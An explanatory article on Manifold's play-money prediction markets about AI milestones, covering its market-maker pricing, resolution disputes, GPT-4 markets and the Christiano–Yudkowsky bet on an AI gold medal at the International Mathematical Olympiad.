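# Manifold's Best-Known Markets on AI Milestones: Prices, Disputes and Resolutions

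## How a Manifold market is priced and resolved

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. Anyone with an account can write a question, open it to bets and later decide the outcome. Prices move as people buy and sell, and readers usually treat them as probabilities, so a price of 30% is roughly the crowd's estimate that the event has a 30% chance of happening. Some of the best-known markets are about whether an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six proof problems for school students, pass a Turing test, or prove the Riemann hypothesis. Traders are betting on another user's decision about the event, so interpreting these prices requires some knowledge of how the site works.

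Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Manifold (prediction market)*. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the project an early grant and announced its official opening in *Open Thread 211*. From September 2024 to March 2025, the company also ran "sweepstakes" markets, whose winners could withdraw cash. It then shut these down, including a version of its IMO market, and went back to play money alone. Manifold told investors in a letter that sweepstakes had been a legally tested way around US limits on election and sports markets, but that regulation and competition had since changed.

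As of late 2026, Manifold is still running and still uses play money. On 18 November 2026, the market page *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* offered newcomers the usual free starting balance and linked to a real-money version of the same bet on another exchange, MNX. According to Digital Today, Stephen Grugett and Ian Phillips, a colleague from Manifold, founded MNX in autumn 2025. Its launch announcement, *Manifold spin off MNX*, lists bets on AI benchmarks, chip prices and company valuations. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) says that MNX does not yet serve customers in the United States.

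Manifold's play money is called mana, written Ṁ. New users get Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more, but Manifold does not convert mana into cash. Bettors buy shares in an outcome, and each share in the correct outcome pays Ṁ1 when the market resolves. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance and buys YES shares at Ṁ0.50 expects to make Ṁ0.10 on each. Manifold encourages regular use with small rewards for daily betting, up to Ṁ25 a day. Users could once turn mana into charity donations, at first at Ṁ100 to the dollar. A 2024 post, *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged readers to donate before that rate fell to Ṁ1,000 to the dollar.

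Manifold uses play money and says that prestige and a sense of progress motivate people to forecast carefully. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, rejects the claim that prediction markets need real stakes, citing an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago. He is not neutral, because he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years.

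### The market maker

A buyer on an ordinary exchange needs a seller. Plenty of Manifold questions attract only a handful of people, so a program called an automated market maker stands ready to trade with anyone at any time. It holds a pool of YES and NO shares. Manifold's *Maniswap*, the document that describes the program, gives two formulas for a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares:

y × n = k

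P = n / (y + n)

The first means that a trade must keep the product of the two holdings equal to a constant, k. The second gives the price of a YES share, which the site displays as the probability.

Suppose the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, so that their product k is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader bets Ṁ50 on YES. One YES share and one NO share together always pay Ṁ1, so the program can turn the Ṁ50 into 50 of each and add them to the pool. It then gives the trader enough YES shares to bring the product back to 10,000. The pool now has 150 NO shares, so it keeps 10,000 / 150 = 66.7 YES shares and the trader gets the other 83.3.

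| Stage | YES in pool | NO in pool | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Ṁ50 added as 50 pairs | 150 | 150 | not yet set |
| 83.3 YES paid out | 66.7 | 150 | 69.2% |

Ignoring fees, the bet moves the market from 50% to about 69%. The trader has paid Ṁ0.60 a share on average, because the price climbed during the purchase. She collects Ṁ83.3 if the market resolves YES, a profit of Ṁ33.3, and loses her Ṁ50 if it resolves NO. Manifold's own example follows the same steps with smaller numbers, starting from a pool of 3 YES and 2 NO. A bet of 1 on YES buys 2 shares and leaves 2 YES and 3 NO in the pool, which moves the price from 40% to 60%.

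*Designing Prediction Markets* derives the product rule from a single requirement, that the price per share of a very small purchase should equal the probability. If a trader spends a very small amount m and receives s shares, the rule requires (y + m − s)(n + m) = yn. After dropping the negligible terms, this becomes m(y + n) = sn. The price per share, m / s, is then n / (y + n), which is the displayed probability.

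How far a bet moves the price depends on liquidity, the mana available to trade against. In a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, a Ṁ50 bet on YES moves the price from 50% to only 52.4%. According to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, the company adds Ṁ20 of liquidity for each of a market's first 50 traders and Ṁ5 for each one after that, so prices in popular markets become harder to move. In a market with little liquidity, a twenty-point jump may come from one person's Ṁ50 bet.

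The formulas above are the simplest case. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older document, describes the general rule for yes-or-no markets created after 15 March 2022. The program keeps the weighted geometric mean of the two holdings, y^p × n^(1−p), constant, and the creator's opening probability sets the weight p. The price is then pn / (pn + (1 − p)y). When p is 0.5, this is the rule already given. When p is 0.2, a pool with equal holdings opens at 20%. According to a user's post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), binary markets still ran on Maniswap in October 2025, and the program adjusts p when someone adds liquidity.

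### Limit orders, loans and closing dates

Traders can also deal with each other. A limit order is a standing offer to buy YES or NO at a stated price. Once the price reaches that level, Manifold fills incoming bets from such offers before it uses the pool. If somebody has offered to buy NO at 60% in the earlier example of the 100-and-100 pool, the first Ṁ22.5 of the Ṁ50 bet lifts the price from 50% to 60%. The price then stays at 60% while the remaining Ṁ27.5 buys shares from the person with the standing offer, who needs only about Ṁ18 of NO to absorb it. A flat stretch on a price chart can therefore mean either that the crowd has settled on a number or that one trader has placed a large order there.

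Long waits for resolution also distort prices. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within the year and YES trades at 3%. A NO share costs Ṁ0.97 and is worth Ṁ0.99 on average, so a trader who corrects the price earns about 2% on mana that is locked up for a year. Most traders can earn more elsewhere, so the price stays at 3%. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* uses the standard example, a market on whether Jesus will return within the year. The problem is worse for the many AI markets that ran for several years.

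Manifold's remedy is to lend traders back the mana they have bet. Under the scheme in that essay, a trader could borrow 1% of the capital still locked in a bet each day, which returns half of it in about 69 days. The rules have changed repeatedly since. In January 2026 Manifold introduced interest-bearing "margin" loans at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year (*New financial system*, 2026). It also briefly paid 5% annual interest on open positions, but stopped partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. By spring 2026 the interest-free daily loan was 1% to 3% of a trader's positions, depending on membership tier. A non-paying user's total borrowing could not exceed the value of the portfolio minus existing loans, and no single market could account for more than 5% of that value.

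Several traders objected that an overall cap on borrowing brings back the original problem, because once a trader reaches it, mana tied up until 2028 can't be used for next week's bet. One reported raising the smallest edge he would bet on from 1.8% to 4% after free loans temporarily disappeared. If many people trade that way, errors of two or three points in long-dated markets will go uncorrected.

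Every market has a closing date, when trading stops. The creator may reopen the market and extend the date. Payouts are made when the market is resolved, which can happen before or after it closes.

### Who decides the outcome

A yes-or-no market can resolve in four ways: YES, NO, a percentage or N/A. A YES resolution pays Ṁ1 per YES share, and a NO resolution pays Ṁ1 per NO share. A percentage resolution splits the payment between the two, so at 75% a trader with 83.3 YES shares would collect Ṁ62.5. Manifold asks creators to resolve to a percentage only with good justification. N/A cancels the market. Bettors get their mana back, and anyone who sold at a profit has to return the profit, even if that pushes the account below zero. Creators could once resolve markets N/A, but now only moderators or staff can.

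The creator chooses among the other outcomes, and may use personal judgment and hold a position in the market. James Grugett recalls that when the founders described this arrangement, everyone thought it was crazy, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator, and only Scott Alexander saw the point. Grugett credits much of the site's success to letting users ask anything without prior approval. A central team would never have written most of these questions. The drawback is that the rules can be loose enough to depend on one person's taste. One Manifold market asks whether text will be the main medium of the first AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges. Its creator defines computing steps in great detail but accepts any suitable test that the creator considers well designed. During the sweepstakes period, the market stood at 70% and had only four traders.

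Some creators publish standing rules. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi Mowshowitz reserves the right to resolve a market before the outcome is known if it trades above 95% or below 5%, he agrees with the price, and he thinks the remaining gap mostly reflects the cost of locking up mana. For markets several years out, the thresholds are 90% and 10%. This is a sensible way to avoid tying up mana for long periods, but it allows a trader to lose on an event that has not yet been decided.

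Manifold expects creators not to exploit technicalities in their own markets, and to clarify vague or outdated criteria. If the outcome is obvious, a moderator may resolve the market when the creator has been inactive for two weeks; an active creator gets a message and a day to respond. If the criteria are hard to interpret, moderators should first try to get the creator to act, and waiting a couple of months is acceptable. If the creator still doesn't act, three moderators must agree unanimously on an interpretation. If they can't, they resolve the market N/A.

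Moderators may overturn a creator's decision if it is a blatant misresolution, meaning everyone agrees it is wrong under the written criteria. They leave a defensible decision alone, even a poor one. The first time a creator profits from an ambiguous call, moderators give them a warning and the benefit of the doubt, unless the fraud is very obvious. Premature resolutions are easier to handle. On a Manifold market about the Premier League, a trader pointed out that Manchester City could still theoretically win the title despite being 22 points behind with eight games left, and someone who answered the call for moderators offered to reopen the market.

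### Why a price is not simply a probability

Since a defensible but surprising decision stands, traders have to price the decision as well as the event. This is resolution risk, the chance that a market resolves differently from what its headline question suggests. For a market that ends in YES or NO:

price = P(event) × P(YES if it happens) + P(no event) × P(YES if it does not)

Suppose a trader thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of achieving some feat by the deadline. The criteria require a particular kind of evidence, so she estimates a 75% chance that the market resolves YES if the feat happens. She estimates a 2% chance of YES if it doesn't, perhaps because the creator misreads an announcement. The fair price is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 46%, so she shouldn't buy YES at 50% even though she thinks the feat will probably happen.

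An outsider who sees only the 46% price can't work out the 60% without knowing the 75% and the 2%. A perfectly clear question about a less likely event would trade at the same price. Even if the feat becomes certain, this market should rise only to 75% while the doubt about the evidence remains. A comment from the creator can also move the price without any news about AI. If she promises to accept whatever evidence appears, the 75% becomes 100% and the fair price rises to about 61%.

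One trader, commenting on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, finds it more profitable to ask the creator how they would resolve a hypothetical case than to guess at their thinking. The same commenter considers it a weakness of Manifold that some creators favor their own positions when resolving markets, but argues that traders accept such risks knowingly and that the markets are still worth having. Bets are refunded if a market resolves N/A, so the formula still holds if its probabilities of YES are read as conditional on the market not being cancelled. If the creator might resolve to a percentage, the expected payout replaces the chance of YES.

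Calibration and the Brier score help in judging prices after a market resolves. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of events priced at 70% should happen. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports broadly this pattern for Manifold and three other platforms. The Brier score grades a single forecast by squaring the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On Manifold, both measures normally use the market's resolution as the outcome, so a creator's mistake in resolving it counts against the traders who were right about the event.

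## Markets on GPT-4's release and abilities

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the language model behind the original ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. By then Manifold's users had been betting for months on when it would appear, how large it would be and which puzzles it could solve. A Manifold employee who reviewed these markets shortly after the launch described one failure as spectacular, despite having an interest in making the site look good.

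In late 2022 traders thought a quick release was likely. The price fell gradually in the new year, spiked in February when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and jumped after 9 March, when Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said the release was imminent. GPT-4 came out five days after his remark, not as soon as traders had expected in late 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) attributes a drop in one Manifold forecast about the next model to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

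The employee met people at a Manifold party in San Francisco and at a regular dinner who said they were betting on GPT-4 with inside information. One had bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost when the launch slipped. They used anonymous accounts, so the employee couldn't tell whether they had placed the large YES bets in February.

### Bing and the withheld answer

When Bing's chatbot appeared in early February, people at two companies already knew whether it ran on GPT-4. Before Microsoft confirmed the model, it would say only that Bing used its own Prometheus model and a next-generation model, the technology site Neowin reported. Manifold's market on the question stayed at 50–60%. On 14 March, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Fortune (2023) quoted the company's blog post, which told people who had tried the Bing preview in the previous five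 weeks that they had already used an early version of the model.

At 50–60%, the market's Brier score was between 0.25 and 0.16, at best slightly better than a coin toss. Yet GeekWire described the answer as "largely assumed but never confirmed".

Resolution risk may explain part of the gap. Suppose traders were 85% sure that Bing used GPT-4, but saw only a 65% chance that the market would resolve YES if it did, because Microsoft might never say so. Ignoring the chance of a mistaken YES, the fair price is 0.85 × 0.65, or about 55%. The worry was reasonable, since even when Microsoft did confirm it, it described an "early version" that it had customized for search, which a strict market creator might have hesitated to count as GPT-4.

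People who knew the answer also had little reason to correct the price, since they would have been risking their jobs for play money. Anyone who bet anyway would have earned more by being discreet. As the Manifold employee pointed out, a large bet at the market price makes the price spike, so the buyer gets fewer shares for the money. A large limit order to buy YES just above the current price collects shares at a lower price and holds the market near that level. The flat price on Bing therefore doesn't rule out an informed buyer.

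Insiders could bet more freely on what they knew when it was about to become public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement, signed by prominent researchers, about the risk of human extinction from AI. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* (2023) quotes a trader who had signed it in advance and had heard a rumor that it would go online at 2 a.m. She stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as the statement was public, so her bet revealed nothing. A Microsoft engineer betting on Bing in February would have hinted at something the company meant to keep secret for another month, much as laboratories kept their progress secret before the 2025 olympiad.

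### The Monty Fall puzzle

A popular market on whether GPT-4 would solve a probability puzzle called Monty Fall failed badly. The puzzle is a variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car instead of a goat. In the usual version, the host knows where the car is and deliberately opens another door with a goat behind it. In Monty Fall, the host doesn't know where the car is, but he trips and happens to open a door with a goat behind it. The contestant, who has picked door 1 and now sees a goat behind door 3, must decide whether to switch to door 2.

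With the usual host, switching wins two times in three. If you picked door 1 and the car is behind it, the host can open door 2 or door 3, so he opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. An open door 3 is therefore twice as likely when the car is behind door 2. A host who trips is equally likely to hit door 3 in either case, so switching gains nothing.

The employee had perhaps never seen a Manifold price rise so steadily. Bing's chatbot had solved the puzzle in its "precise" mode, and many traders expected GPT-4 to be stronger than Bing. Then people tried the puzzle on GPT-4 and reported results such as 0 out of 7 and 0 out of 10.

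Bing and GPT-4 were the same model, so traders had effectively seen GPT-4 solve the puzzle before it failed. Some users attributed the difference to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but a Microsoft manager said it was roughly the same across Bing's modes. The remaining explanations were the hidden instructions or some other processing around the model. One user reported that GPT-4 got the puzzle right every time if asked whether it was sure of its first answer. A question about whether "GPT-4" can solve something is incomplete unless it specifies the product, the prompt and which reply counts.

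The successor market, Manifold's *Will GPT-5 get the Monty Fall problem correct?*, gave the exact wording of the puzzle but left much of the procedure open. Its creator planned to ask GPT-5 personally or have a friend do it. One trader put the puzzle to Google's Gemini Advanced ten times and got the answer "switch" seven times. If the market depends on a single attempt, luck matters a great deal, and a model that answers correctly 30% of the time should give a price of about 30%, however well traders understand it.

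Traders on the Manifold page also disagreed about the puzzle itself. One argued that stipulating a goat behind the opened door makes opening it by accident equivalent to opening it on purpose, at least if the host can't open the contestant's own door. Another thought human experts would be split and any price above 70% or below 30% was too confident. The market later reached 91%.

A smaller miss came from a market by Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist at the Sentience Institute, on whether credible experts would claim that GPT-4 is sentient. When the market was new and had few traders, it stood at 16%, a price the Manifold employee found surprisingly high. Accrue's *Markets by Ace*, a listing on a site that tracks prediction markets, includes a very similar question that drew 46 traders and finished at 1%. If the answer was NO, the early 16% price had a Brier score of only about 0.03.

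### Questions OpenAI did not answer

The launch settled the release date and let people test the puzzle, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and data from its technical report, citing competition and safety. Traders had been betting on several of these details, especially the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is the usual measure of its size.

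Social media users had spread the idea that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. Accrue's *Markets by Max Ghenis* lists a market on this claim as resolved, with 81 traders and a final price of 1%. The claim could be settled without an exact figure from OpenAI because credible estimates were so far below 100 trillion.

Narrower questions, such as how many parameters GPT-4 had, were much harder. In the forum thread *GPT-4 Specs*, one participant reasoned that a model that fits on one computing node can have at most about 343 billion parameters, because a node with eight A100 chips has up to 640 gigabytes of memory (counting in binary gigabytes) and each parameter takes two bytes. Someone later pointed out in the thread that OpenAI could split the model across several nodes. Another participant estimated about 400 billion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion, based on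 an estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Anonymous sources in the press were saying 1 trillion.

Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts instead of trading shares, asked twice how many parameters GPT-4 would have. *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020) drew 110 forecasters and a median of 3.6 trillion, and is recorded as resolving Ambiguous on 1 January 2023, before the model was out. RyanBeck (2022) asked again in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*. The community's figure was 1.765 trillion, close to the 1.8 trillion that people commonly repeat as GPT-4's size. Metaculus resolved this question Ambiguous too, in January 2025, so forecasters who may well have been right got no credit. Astral Codex Ten noted in April 2023 that a question on Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, was stuck because OpenAI hadn't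 given a parameter count.

Manifold's question *Is GPT-4 a mixture of experts?* got an answer. A mixture of experts is a model divided into parts, with a gate that sends each piece of text to only some of them, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters every time. At one point the market was at about 61%, while the probability of a dense GPT-4 was 33% in a separate market. A trader noticed that this left 67% for all non-dense designs, so the two prices implied a 61/67, or 91%, chance that a non-dense GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. The trader thought this was too high, because other non-dense designs exist and mixtures of experts had performed poorly in the past.

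The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis then published what it presented as GPT-4's architecture. Traders repeated its argument that a dense model must load every parameter from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A chatbot needs to produce roughly 8 to 33 tokens a second to keep up with human readers, and a dense model with a trillion parameters couldn't reach 33 even on eight of Nvidia's newest chips. OpenAI was reportedly serving a larger model at reading speed on older chips, so that model had to be leaving most of its parameters unused for each token.

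Some traders considered the matter closed. Others replied that OpenAI had confirmed nothing, and one suggested that the story could be a ploy to mislead rival laboratories. Trading reopened because there was no official confirmation. The market later resolved YES, apparently in March 2024, based on a link that a comment had described as possibly containing a hint. That answer was probably correct, but it rested on a weaker standard of evidence than the one used to justify reopening the market. Anyone who had held NO because they expected OpenAI to stay silent lost as a result.

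Manifold's *Will GPT-4 be trained (roughly) compute-optimally using the best-known scaling laws* is a market on whether OpenAI balanced the model's size against its training data in the best way then known. It resolves YES if the amount of data is within 20% of what the best-known formula prescribes. When the question was written, that formula came from Chinchilla, a model built by Google's DeepMind. The market was still open at 30% in a copy from April 2025, with a promise to extend it until the answer is known. One trader asked whether a better formula known only inside OpenAI would count as "known". Another argued that a company with hundreds of millions of queries to answer should train a smaller model for longer, because each answer would then be cheaper. That would point to NO.

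The worked example in the rules is also wrong. It lists 12 trillion tokens of training data for a model with 100 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the example should list 2 trillion tokens. Even if OpenAI disclosed everything, people could therefore argue about whether to follow the formula or the example.

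### Leaving it to the creator

When facts are missing, a market's creator can also decide when the evidence is good enough. One Manifold market was about whether code-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had released for writing computer code, was the largest in a series of models it had trained to predict GPT-4's performance, all much smaller than GPT-4. The creator promised to resolve the market YES or NO once they were more than 90% confident.

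The rule set no deadline and didn't say what would count as evidence, so traders had to guess what would convince the creator. Even a well-calibrated creator who resolved at just over 90% confidence would be wrong almost one time in ten. The creator eventually went inactive. Only three people had traded, betting a total of Ṁ35. One comment, which reads like pasted chatbot output, called YES a reasonable resolution. Another noted that the largest of the small models used about 1/10,000 as much computing power as GPT-4, while GPT-3 used about 1/100 as much. That is good evidence for NO, since code-davinci-002 descended from GPT-3.

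A moderator resolved the market N/A, deciding that it wasn't worth investigating because it was explicitly subjective and its creator was gone. The one other remaining holder who commented didn't mind. This was sensible with so little mana at stake, but it left a question with usable public evidence unanswered.

Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* had the same weakness on a larger scale. Benchmark scores are public, but the creator required a win on "at least X" major benchmarks and promised to specify X later. The market attracted 73 traders and Ṁ24,000 in bets. When it resolved N/A, its text still had X in place of a number.

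### Rules written after GPT-4

Because OpenAI had been so secretive about GPT-4, Mira, the creator of Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?*, kept the market open until 2030. She argued that Manifold's loans made the long wait bearable. The market's description lists the accepted sources: OpenAI, Microsoft, their current or former executives, and employees directly involved in building the model. A journalist's report is enough if the information clearly comes from one of them.

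It is unclear how the market resolves if nobody confirms the number by then. Under the written rules, it resolves NO if the conditions for YES aren't met, but a comment by Mira suggests N/A for a lack of information. Suppose traders are 90% sure that GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters and see a 50% chance of official confirmation whether or not it does. The fair price of YES is then 45% if the market resolves NO without confirmation, but 90% if it resolves N/A, because traders get a refund. The market was still open at 93% in a Manifold copy from May 2026, which makes sense only if traders expect N/A or are almost certain that the number will come out.

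A related Manifold market, on whether GPT-5 has fewer parameters than GPT-4, had 109 traders and a price of 28%. One trader argued for NO on the basis of cost, saying that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights it published, for less than $4 million, and that a version scaled up to 1.75 trillion parameters would cost about $100 million, probably less than OpenAI had spent on GPT-5. Another trader asked whether the market would ever resolve and was told that details might leak or outsiders might find a way to estimate the size.

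Manifold's *Which LLM has more parameters?* compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, and can resolve to N/A or a percentage if the answer is still unknown by 2030. Its description includes an AI-generated summary that lists 12.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5 as "confirmed". The creator's own list has a question mark next to GPT-4.5 and a note that the summary may not be trustworthy.

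## The Christiano–Yudkowsky market on an AI gold medal in mathematics

Manifold's market on an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) grew out of an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of AI. Christiano is a researcher who competed at the olympiad in 2008, and Yudkowsky is a writer who expects AI to advance more abruptly than Christiano does. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. Three months later, Christiano (2022) recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

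Contestants at the olympiad have 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and graders award up to 7 points for each written proof. Roughly the top 8% get gold. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required five, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress.

Both men based their forecasts on the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for an AI to win gold under exam conditions. Its rules required developers to publish their AI before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and restated his forecast as a chance of at least 16% that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's forecast still required the AI to be built before the contest. Traders later argued at length about which of these two events they were betting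 on.

Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. He defined this as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Gold seemed easier because an AI could win it without solving such a problem. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, and computers can work through most geometry problems. In a lucky year, one or two of the other problems would also suit computers, and an AI would have four contests in which this could happen.

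A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought the gap between 8% and 4% should be much wider. The commenter argued that a dedicated AI might have scored 35 points at the 2015 olympiad without being anywhere near able to do the combinatorics in problem 6. At the 2025 olympiad, two AI systems scored exactly 35 and failed to solve problem 6, which was also a combinatorics problem.

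### One bit of credit

The two men staked no money. Christiano proposed to measure the winner's credit in bits, where one bit means that the winner gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the loser did. He treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, which gives:

AI wins gold: log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

No AI wins gold: log2(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Under this scoring, someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano soon withdrew this advice because neither of them had thought about the question for long. One commenter would have favored Yudkowsky by only 1.05 to 1 after a gold medal.

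Christiano thought a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. He expected a silver or bronze to change neither. The updates for a gold were large, given that he described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

### The price from 2022 to July 2025

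Austin Chen, Manifold's co-founder, turned the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet into the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It resolves YES if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Chen later noted, following Christiano, that only the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests would qualify.

| Date | Price of YES | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader buys NO |
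| 25 July 2024 | About 69% | DeepMind announces a silver-level result |
| Early 2025 | 81% to 85% | OpenAI's o3 model |
| About 12 July 2025 | 45% | Three days before the contest |
| 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announces a gold-level result |

The first prices were far above both men's forecasts. The trader who pushed the market from 58% down to 40% called the bet a steal but complained that it would lock up money for years. At 58%, a NO share cost Ṁ0.42. If Christiano's 8% was right, the share was worth Ṁ0.92, a return of about 22% a year until the end of 2025. At 40%, the share cost Ṁ0.60 and the return fell to about 12% a year. Because betting NO meant locking up mana for years, the 40% price is poor evidence that the crowd disagreed with both forecasters.

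In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems, earning 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Notes on the market's price chart link a rise of 20 percentage points to an early article about the result, since retracted, and a rise of 30 percentage points to DeepMind's announcement. At the resulting price of 69%, Yudkowsky's expected credit was 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13, or about 0.65 bits.

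Even with another point, the 2024 systems would have exceeded the time limit. They took up to three days on some problems, as the programmer Simon Willison noted when comparing them with their successors. In the comments of a sister market, *Will an AI get bronze or silver (but not gold)*, its creator provisionally ruled out the result because the systems had taken about 15 times as long as allowed. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand, which the creator was willing to accept. Some traders objected that the Lean version of problem 6 already contained the answer, the number 2. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who assessed the solutions for DeepMind, explained that the system had produced several hundred guesses of its own and eliminated many with counterexamples.

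The speed problem kept the price near 70% through the autumn, even after OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Large limit orders probably helped hold it there. One trader offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of NO at 72%, and another, celebrating the return of Manifold's loans, later offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of YES at 70%.

The next rise followed o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. One trader on Manifold called the jump to 85% a "pretty crazy vibeshift" from a year earlier. Another didn't see why o3 should matter, since AlphaProof had caused the original jump and there had been no news of it since July. The best reply was that o3 offered a second route to gold if DeepMind did nothing. If a trader gave an AlphaProof-style system a 70% chance and a general reasoning model an independent 40% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.3 × 0.6, or 82%,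 close to where the market settled. In February 2025 DeepMind published a paper in which AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set since 2000, better than an average gold medalist. One trader placed an order to buy YES at up to 91%.

At the end of March, researchers reported that leading language models had scored under 5% on the USAMO, the American olympiad that helps select the US team. The trader who posted this on Manifold thought it should make the site's AI enthusiasts much less optimistic. Another pointed out that the market wasn't limited to language models, and the first agreed that they had never been the most likely way to win gold. Both companies later won gold using language models.

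By about 12 July the price had fallen to 45%. Roughly 2,900 people had traded about Ṁ5 million, and the market had about Ṁ100,000 of liquidity. A Ṁ10,000 bet would have moved a price near 50% by only about five points, so it would have taken a lot of selling to push the price down this far.

The evidence improved after the USAMO scores came out, so the scores can't explain the whole fall. By the time of Epoch AI's preview, the best public models could solve two of the six USAMO problems, and in May Google had announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of its Gemini model, could solve a third. DeepMind's silence about AlphaProof is a better explanation. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, conditional on DeepMind releasing a result. A trader who accepted that figure and saw a 65% chance of a release would arrive at 0.70 × 0.65, or about 46%, before adding anything for language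 models. Traders were also still worried about the time limit, and by then Christiano had published a long list of conditions that an AI would have to meet.

### Built before the contest, or able by the end of the year

Chen's market description quoted both men, so it contained both deadlines. On the day of DeepMind's silver-medal result, he changed the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". This clarified what "by 2025" meant, but drew attention to the question of whether an AI would count if it had been trained on the solutions. Olympiad solutions appear online within a day or so, so an AI trained in October 2025 could have had the July solutions in its training data and still show "technical capability" by December.

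When a trader asked about the deadline, Chen answered on Manifold that it remained the end of 2025 unless Yudkowsky said otherwise. He also confirmed that a statement from either Christiano or Yudkowsky was enough. If the two disagreed, he would wait for them to confer and then resolve YES.

This rule favored YES in any borderline case. Suppose a disputed result appears late in the year, with a 30% chance that Christiano accepts it, a 50% chance that Yudkowsky does, and a 20% chance that both do. The market then resolves YES with probability 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2, or 60%, which is higher than either individual probability. One trader refused to bet for this reason, expecting a company to announce in December that it had filtered the 2025 problems out of its training data. The trader saw no way to be more than 80% confident about how Christiano or Yudkowsky would judge that.

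In a related argument in January 2025, a trader called AdamK proposed testing o3 on the 2024 olympiad and resolving the market if it won gold, provided that OpenAI could show the model hadn't seen the questions. Eric Neyman, who bought Ṁ10,000 of NO during the exchange, replied that an AI built after a contest couldn't count as built before it. Christiano sided with Neyman. He wrote on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

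Yudkowsky never committed himself as clearly. When a trader asked how likely he was to rule on edge cases, he answered on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and hopefully write it up, because it had been "fairly noticeable". By then, traders had noticed a gap between this market and others on the same contest, and one asked Chen for more clarity.

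### Christiano's conditions

By 12 July Christiano had set out his conditions for conceding. He required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold, not counting partial credit. The AI could write in ordinary language or in a formal one such as Lean, and people could translate the problems for it as long as the translation gave no help. If a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer itself.

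The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, with no limit on computing power. If a company reported times for only some problems, Christiano would assume that the system had divided its remaining time equally among the others. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost instantly, each of the other two problems that day would get 2.25 hours, so a solution that took three hours wouldn't count. If a company gave no times and wouldn't clarify, and the design seemed to benefit from a very large computing budget, he would assume that the system had exceeded the time limit.

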